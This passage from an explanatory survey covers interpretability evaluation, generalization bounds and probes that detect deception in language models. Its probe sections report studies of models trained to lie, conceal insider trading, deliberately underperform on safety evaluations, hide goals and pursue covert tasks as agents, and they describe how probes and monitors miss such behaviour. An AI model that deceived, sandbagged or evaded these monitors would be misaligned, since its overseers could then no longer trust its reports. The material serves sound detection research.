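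- **False alarm.** On marked images, how similar is the normal network's explanation to the spurious network's? A high value is bad, because a sound network would look defective.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with an index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They tested four methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

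| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted a known tag fairly well, but none reliably highlighted the blur. Guided backpropagation did best on the known tag but also gave the most false alarms. Even the maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map of the tag, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks, so a heatmap that highlights a tag is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

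The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot alert someone to a tag they don't know about. The score of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this, but the other three scores, from 0.35 to 0.39, mean that the defective network's maps differed from the normal network's. The defect may not have caused the difference, since two normal networks trained separately could also produce different maps. And someone who has only the defective network can't compare its maps with normal ones.

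They tested the second family of methods, concept activation, with TCAV. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. When they included the spurious signal as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe at the 5 percent significance level, but not on the blur. When they tested only the ordinary concepts, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly for any of the signals. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

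The third family ranks training images by their estimated influence on the network's loss for a test image. When the test image had the signal, the top-ranked training images for a spurious network more often had it too. But the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, a common measure of quality, was also higher for the spurious network. Someone who relied on that measure could have preferred the defective network.

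TCAV needs a person to name the concept. ACE, one of the methods that find concepts automatically, cuts images into segments and groups them. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings:

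| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to clearly reject the spurious network. The explanations made them more cautious, but the median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the spurious one.

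Among participants who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the network that relied on a spurious signal, and only when the signal was visible. Acting on a chart that names the tag is probably easier than judging a heatmap. The participants were judging pictures of dogs, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these measures understate what explanations contain. When they replaced heatmaps with pure noise in one check, the noise still scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for ideal heatmaps, so a heatmap can score high on similarity without containing any information about the signal.

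Their alternative replaces the person with a trained classifier. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict whether a single explanation came from a spurious network, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The score is the classifier's accuracy, which was 0.512 on the noise heatmaps, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

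For real explanations, they used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image:

| Method | 2D: square | 2D: stripe | 2D: noise | 3D: square | 3D: stripe | 3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
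| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score was above 0.5. For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98 percent accurate on heatmaps of images that had no signal and did not belong to the marked class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the defect to a person.

The two studies measure different things, and their results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether explanations look different and whether people act on them. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a classifier can detect the difference. This amounts to training a probe on explanations, so a high score does not mean a person could use the information.

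The studies also use the word "unknown" differently. The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which contained the signal it had to detect. An assessor with one suspect network has no such examples, and neither did the participants who received no warning. Cardozo and colleagues show that a better tool could exist, but they don't give assessors a way to find a new kind of defect. Their concept method also differs from TCAV, so its low scores are not evidence against TCAV.

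### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Planted defects test only the cases that researchers try. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on methods that give every input feature a number for its contribution. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions of all features add up to the network's output for this input minus its average output over a chosen baseline.
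- **Linearity.** If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method based on averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The difficulty appears even with a single feature. Suppose a pneumonia score depends only on the brightness of the image's corner, which is 0.8 in one X-ray and 0 (black) in the baseline. In network P, the score rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.8, and keeps rising. In network Q, it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.5, drops to 0.6 at 0.8, and keeps falling. By completeness, the attribution is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both networks, but making the corner slightly brighter raises the score in P and lowers it in Q. If Q's score fell back to 0.2 at a brightness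 of 0.8, the attribution would be zero even though the score depends on the corner.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any two behaviours near an input, such as rising and falling, or flat and changing. Someone sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide which behaviour the network has. Let specificity be the chance of correctly recognizing the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognizing the second, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

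specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result.

The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, as a black image usually does. The second is that the possible networks are flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are this flexible, but linear models are not, and these methods do work for linear models.

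The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to random guessing on images. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas an assessor usually wants to know about a whole region.

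Attributing a model's output to groups of features may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but gives a positive result for groups.

Other routes also remain open. A plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a change in a feature, provided that the change is small enough. For larger changes, the assessor can simply run the network on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a real dependence on one feature with

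sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where n is the number of runs, δ is the size of the change in the feature, ε is the smallest change in the output that counts, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs are needed for more than 90 percent.

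An assessor who wants to test a specific change, such as covering the hospital tag in one X-ray, needs to run the network only twice. The number of runs grows quickly when nobody knows which features to change, and heatmaps and TCAV also did worst in that case.

### Training a network to use named concepts

Another approach is to build the explanation into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the network predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then grades the arthritis. An ordinary network can be converted by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalizing wrong concept values during training, which is the only stage that needs concept labels.

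Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits the second part to the true concept labels, while sequential training fits it to the first part's predictions. Joint training fits both parts together, with a setting that balances concept errors against errors in the final label.

| Network | Knee: error in grade | Knee: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
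|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary, with linear probes for the concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knee data, but it lowered accuracy on the bird data by at least 2.4 percentage points. The bottleneck networks also predicted the concepts much more accurately than linear probes on the ordinary networks did.

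The main advantage of a bottleneck is that people can edit its concept values. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. An edit also shows whether the grade depends on the concept value, without a CAV.

But a bottleneck does not stop the first part of the network from using a spurious signal. A pneumonia network could infer "cloudy area in the lung" from the hospital tag and then predict pneumonia from that concept in a reasonable way. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a network can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the validation data contain them too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful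 in the input, but it relied on post hoc explanations, which have the weaknesses described above. A more direct test would be to add the tag to clear X-rays and check whether the "cloudy area" value rises.

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues extended the approach to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. One of its developers is Julius Adebayo, the first author of the 2018 and 2022 studies. The model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

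score = contributions of the named concepts + residual

The residual is the part of the score that the concepts do not account for. If a score of 2.0 consists of 1.2 from one concept, 0.5 from another and a residual of 0.3, we can calculate without rerunning the model that removing the first concept lowers the score to 0.8.

The concept layer takes up 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments that varied computing power about a thousandfold, the penalty for adding the concept layer was small and did not grow, while concept predictions became more accurate. This is good evidence that the method is practical at this size, though the largest models are much bigger.

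The sum is exact for the model's internal variables, but their names may still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. The calculated effect of removing it would be correct, but its name would describe only part of what it does. They also do not claim to explain how the rest of the network computes the concepts from the text. Planting a defect is still a useful check, because it can show whether a signal reaches the output through a variable with a harmless name or through the residual.

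## Using a probe to predict failures on new data

A planted defect tests whether a method can find a fault that someone already knows about. People who rely on a network also want a warning when it gives a wrong or dishonest answer. To provide one, researchers train a probe to predict the failure itself, using the labels "failed" and "did not fail" instead of labels such as hospital or part of speech. The probe only has to score failures above other cases, including on data unlike its training data. Most recent work of this kind is on language models.

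### Building the probe

The assessor first has to define the failure, because wrong labels make any score based on them wrong. Wrong answers are easy to label when the right ones are known, but lies are harder, because a lie is usually a statement that the model believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may only have learned to say it. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid much of this problem by training on cases that can be labelled from the text alone, such as a model contradicting a tool result it has just received.

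The next step is to collect examples that differ in the failure and in little else. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in 2025 for their probes of strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Each pair contains the same true statement, for example about the blue whale. In one version the instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a deceptive one. The probe uses activations from only the first part of the statement, before the model is committed to a true or false ending. The words are identical in both versions, so the probe can learn only from how the instruction changes the activations.

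The assessor then fits the probe, usually a logistic regression at one layer, and freezes it. Held-out pairs show whether the fit worked. To test whether the probe detects deception more generally, the assessor needs data with other situations and other reasons to lie. The assessor should also run a detector that reads only the output on the same cases, because if it does equally well, reading the activations has not improved detection.

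Finally, the probe needs a threshold score above which it flags a response. A common choice is the score that 1 percent of ordinary, harmless responses exceed. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it cannot show how many failures the probe will catch in use.

### Where failure probes have worked

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The tests included cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, which is strong for probes trained on simple facts.

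The probe was originally reported to detect 96 percent of lies in a role-playing dataset at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues found that this detection rate was too high because the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When they set the threshold from whole responses, detection fell to 73.2 percent.

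Google DeepMind has brought probes into everyday use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They flag harmful prompts rather than false answers, but they also have to work on unfamiliar data. The team trained most of them on short prompts only and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99 percent of these requests in long prompts.

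Averaging scores over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful request among many ordinary tokens. Suppose an ordinary token scores −1, and each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 9. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 9 − 80) / 100 = 1, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.998. The probe that the team selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, which is 9 in both prompts. It missed only 3 percent of the attacks in long prompts. However, the highest of many windows is more likely to be high by chance, and this probe flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for the averaging probe.

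To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this weighted measure, the selected probe's test error was 2.64 percent. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge each prompt, had an error of 2.04 percent at more than 10,000 times the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the other 8 percent to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe missed 26 percent of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, about twice Flash's rate.

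Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood, from 28 families of tasks and used them to train probes that read six layers. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, also a hidden one. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "no" and "yes". The probes' best AUROCs on two collections of tasks were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions.

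The probes had a larger lead at a strict threshold. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate for both methods, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a text monitor did. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds using the test runs, so someone who has to choose a threshold beforehand may do worse.

### Comparing with a detector that reads only the output

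A probe can score well at predicting failures because the failures are easy to recognize from the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to predict whether two small reasoning models had solved hard mathematics problems. The probe scored 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on one and 0.77 on the other. Before the tests, the researchers had decided to credit a probe with using information in the activations only if it beat the text classifier by at least 0.05. The probe's lead was smaller than that on both models, although adding its score to the text features did improve the predictions.

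Wording can be an even better clue. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers. In one of its datasets, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For the Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. A rule that flags every denial of knowledge would score 0.916 there without using any activations.

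Probes are most useful when the text doesn't help. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two versions of a model that both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was false for one version, which the team had trained to pursue that goal, and true for the other. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, but the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

The team also tried a simpler method, which was to ask the models whether they had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe. An assessor who can see these probabilities should try this method before building a probe.

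A model's written reasoning may also reveal a lie. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, a language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. The comparison favours reading the reasoning, because the team had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

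### When the new data differ in kind

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, October 2026) repeated the instruction-pair method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the five probes scored 1.000 on held-out pairs. The best probe scored 0.722 on two new datasets pooled into one.

The pooled figure combines two very different results. The best score was 0.992 on the AI Liar dataset and 0.706 on Roleplaying, which supplies 742 of the 796 examples. The honest and deceptive versions in AI Liar, like those in the training pairs, have identical answers and differ only in their instructions, whereas those in Roleplaying have the same instructions and different answers. The probes may therefore have learned to recognize instructions that call for deception, which is little help in telling lies from honest answers when the instructions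 are the same. Model size may also matter, because the 2025 probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help. On ten deception datasets, a probe trained with the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The team then wrote dozens of other instruction pairs with a language model's help, and the single probe that did best on validation data raised the average to 0.721. They also trained 23 probes on more specific instructions, most of them for one type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Using the best of these 23 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

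That larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results. Picking the best of 23 probes this way also favours those that scored well by chance. A user would have to know in advance which type of deception to expect. Natarajan and colleagues think this is feasible for organisations with a specific threat in mind, and their tests on synthetic data give some support for this.

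When the team trained probes directly on examples from each dataset, the AUROC on the remaining examples was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets, so the weak results do not mean that the activations lacked the information. The probes trained on instruction pairs had found a direction that separated those pairs but was less useful on other data.

A threshold can fail even when the ranking holds up fairly well. Cooney and colleagues tested the 2025 design on models they had instructed to lie and then on models they had trained to lie. The median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, but the balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing. If false alarms stayed at the intended 1 percent, the probe caught only 5 percent of the lies, since (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52.

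Al Zami and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a probe at the middle layer of the Llama model ranked the false denials of knowledge well but flagged none of them at the preset threshold. This can happen when a new kind of data shifts all the scores. For example, if lies score between 2 and 3 and honest answers between 0 and 1, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 4 set on other data flags none of the lies.

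### Two perfect probes with opposite predictions

A probe can also rank new cases in exactly the wrong order. In September 2026, Jayabahu showed this with a simple game. A language model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The probe's task is to read the true bit from the activations just before the model answers.

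Suppose the assessor trains the probe on conversations with allies only, because these are the cases where the model behaves well. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same. A probe that reads the true bit and a probe that reads the required answer therefore make identical predictions:

| Conversation | True bit | Required answer | Probe that reads the true bit | Probe that reads the required answer |
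|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No number of conversations with allies can distinguish the two. On conversations with rivals, one has an AUROC of 1 and the other an AUROC of 0. This is the same kind of non-identifiability that arises when different explanations fit a network equally well, except that here the competing descriptions predict opposite things about new data.

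Jayabahu found that two probes can both be perfect on held-out data and still perform very differently on new data. He kept the weights of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fixed and varied the wording of its instructions. He trained the first probe on conversations with allies under a reference wording and then froze it. He trained the second on conversations with allies under the new wording. Under one of these wordings, both probes were right on every held-out conversation with an ally, but on the same conversations with rivals, the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080.

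Someone who had only the refitted probe could wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, even though the other probe could still read it. They could also wrongly conclude that the model was honest. If the true bit is 1 and the model tells a rival 0, a probe that reads the required answer also gives 0, so a monitor that compares the probe's output with the model's answer would find no mismatch. Reversing the scores would turn 0.080 into 0.920, but the assessor would need examples of lies to know to reverse them. Selectivity would probably not reveal the problem either, because both probes are linear and have the same capacity to memorize.

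Subhnil and colleagues found a similar conflict in ordinary reasoning errors. They restarted each model at several points in a failed solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. Some solutions remained recoverable throughout, while others were lost at a particular step. On the larger model, the probe they trained on final answers missed 81 percent of the solutions lost partway and 47 percent of those that remained recoverable. It rated a solution lost partway as more likely to be correct than a recoverable one 76 percent of the time. Another probe, trained on the restarts' success rates, did so only 40 percent of the time.

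Both probes read the same layers of the same model, but a person using them to prioritize cases would start with different ones. The probes differ in their labels and in several details of training, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. A probe's accuracy at spotting wrong answers doesn't show whether it can identify the ones worth a second attempt, so a user who needs that should test for it directly.

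### Proposed repairs

Jayabahu's main fix is to train the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, labelled with the true bit. The required answer then differs from the label half the time, so a probe that reads the required answer no longer fits the labels. He tested this on a Gemma model that he had rewarded for deceiving rivals until it lied to them every time. Probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while those trained on both scored 1.000 in all three training runs. The probes trained on both also had about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the gain. The instructions state the secret bit, so the probes may also be reading a copy of the prompt.

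This repair needs labelled lies, which is the larger obstacle in practice. A company that has never caught its model lying has none from that model. It can use lies from other models or from artificial situations, but then it again relies on the probe generalizing.

Freezing one probe instead of refitting it helps when the assessor wants to compare prompts or versions of a model. Across 14 wordings of the instructions, refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen one between 0.875 and 1.000. But frozen probes can also fail, so it is safest to report results from both frozen and refitted probes. When Jayabahu moved probes from the game with a stated bit to one where the model had to work the bit out, the score on one model fell to 0.282, although probes trained on the new game reached 1.000.

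In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to remove misleading directions before fitting the probe. They computed the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model looked at the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and rated how well the contrast was likely to carry over to other situations. The probe used only the 19 components with the top rating. Its AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Choosing the components using labelled test data gave 0.929 and 0.832, so better choices exist, but nobody yet knows how to find them all without such labels.

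Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by giving a model questions that it could answer and questions that nobody could, and writing the same denial after each. They subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other to get a direction. Since the denial never changes, its wording cannot produce the difference. They then tested this direction on lies and honest denials with the same text. It separated them on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth.

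Training on a wide range of falsehoods has given the best results so far. In experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, performance on agents kept improving up to the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. They also tested on eight models trained to lie, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that had learned to underperform in mathematics. They argue that this last model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked, in which case its denial is not a lie. That may well be right, but it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from a bad probe or from honest answers mislabeled as lies.

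### How many alarms are real

Even a probe that generalizes well can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 answers, and a probe catches 90 percent of failures and flags 1 percent of good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are failures and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 good answers, which is 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8 percent. In general,

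share of alarms that are real = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the rate of failures, d is the share of failures that the probe catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With d at 90 percent and f at 1 percent, the result depends heavily on r:

| Rate of failures | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

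Many test sets have about as many failures as good answers, as in the first row. An assessor who reads that 99 percent of alarms were real should therefore ask how common failures were in the test set.

Detecting 90 percent of failures at this false-alarm rate is also optimistic when the failures are lies. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors, setting the threshold to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, and none caught more than 47 percent of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, about 4.5 percent of alarms would be real at that detection rate.

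A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many failures, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and only the strictest ones are practical. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but it detected only 18.9 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

Those false-alarm rates are per turn, and an agent may take many turns to finish a task. If an honest run has 20 turns, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. An assessor should therefore ask whether a false-alarm rate applies to a token, a turn or a whole run.

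Lowering the false-alarm rate helps most. In the example with 100,000 answers, a rate of 0.1 percent would leave about 100 false alarms, and 47 percent of alarms would be real if the probe still caught 90 failures. A second check can have a similar effect. Suppose a slower detector checks only the 1,089 alarms, about 1 percent of the answers, and confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62 percent are real. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same wording, the second check will remove fewer false alarms.

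An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate after deployment without labels. When failures are this rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of answers the probe flags is close to the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the failures the probe misses look like ordinary answers until someone checks them another way.

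## Computing a bound from the training data, and why it is usually vacuous

Unlike a failure probe, which scores individual answers, a generalization bound gives an upper limit on the overall error rate. An assessor can compute a bound from held-out data, which usually give a tight one, or from the training data. The simplest training-data bounds are vacuous for a network of ordinary size, meaning that they don't rule out any error rate, and theorists disagree about how tight better versions can be.

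### One network and a fresh test set

Suppose a network is finished, and someone then draws n new labelled examples independently from the source. Let L be the network's error on the whole source and L̂ its error on the n examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits the chance that the sample looks much better than the truth:

P(L − L̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

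Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives the held-out bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ L̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the margin is √(3.0 / 20,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If a network misclassifies 5 percent of the test examples, the bound on its true error is 6.2 percent. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the margin is the same for a network of any size.

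### From one network to every possible network

The same formula does not work on training data, because training selects the network for doing well on those examples. For example, if 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one gets all ten right. That person's error on the ten tosses is zero, but their error on future tosses is still 50 percent.

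The usual correction is to cover every network that training could have produced. Let H be this set, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let |H| be the number of networks in it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that at least one network in H has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most

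|H| e^(−2nε²)

Setting this to δ and solving for ε again gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in H satisfies

L − L̂ ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Since the bound holds for every network in H, it holds for the trained one, however training chose it.

The finite-class bound is also useful for test sets. If a developer tries 100 versions of a network on the same 10,000 test examples and keeps the best, |H| is 100, and the margin rises from 1.2 to just under 2 points. The increase is small because the margin depends on |H| only through its logarithm. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that a validation set can in this sense make any class of networks effectively small.

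### The bound for a real network

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.7 million parameters. If a computer stores each one in 32 bits, the network takes up 374.4 million bits, and there are 2 to the power of 374.4 million possible settings. Then ln|H| is 374.4 million × 0.693, or about 259.5 million. For 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound is

√((259,500,000 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 51

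The bound therefore limits the gap to 5,100 percentage points. This is valid but vacuous, because no gap can exceed 100 points. To get the bound below 100 points at this precision, the developer would need about 130 million training images.

The other way to lower the bound is to make H smaller. There are at most 2 to the power of b networks that someone can describe in b bits, using a code fixed before seeing the data. The table shows how short the description has to be for 50,000 images:

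| Length of the description | Bits per parameter | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 374.4 million bits | 32 | 51 |
| 11.7 million bits | 1 | 9 |
| 144,000 bits | 0.012 | 1 |
| 36,000 bits | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 350 bits | 0.00003 | 0.05 |

Even at one bit per parameter, the bound is 900 percentage points. To be useful for a yes-or-no diagnosis, it must limit the gap to less than 50 percentage points even if the training error is zero, so the network's description must be shorter than 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds replace the plain count of networks and are meant to bring the gap below that threshold.

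A bound computed from the training data is meant to explain why learning works. A test set is the right tool for measuring how often a network errs, but it cannot explain why a network with millions of spare parameters did not just memorize its examples, or predict what would happen with more data or a wider network. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five requirements for a bound that explains generalization: it should be small, depend on width and depth as the real gap between training and test error does, apply to the network as trained, rise when more of the training labels are random, and fall with more data as fast as the real gap. They found no bound that met even the first four.

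### Counting labellings instead of networks

Counting networks makes the bound looser than necessary, because many different settings of the weights label all inputs identically to one another. Two classical measures instead count what a class of networks can do.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. If three points in the plane do not lie on one line, straight lines can split them in all eight ways. No four points can be split in all sixteen ways, so lines have a VC dimension of 3. Nagarajan and Kolter cite a VC bound that grows as depth × width / √n for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. With five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, that expression is about 21, without constants and logarithmic factors.

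Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on the actual inputs:

R = E[max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)]

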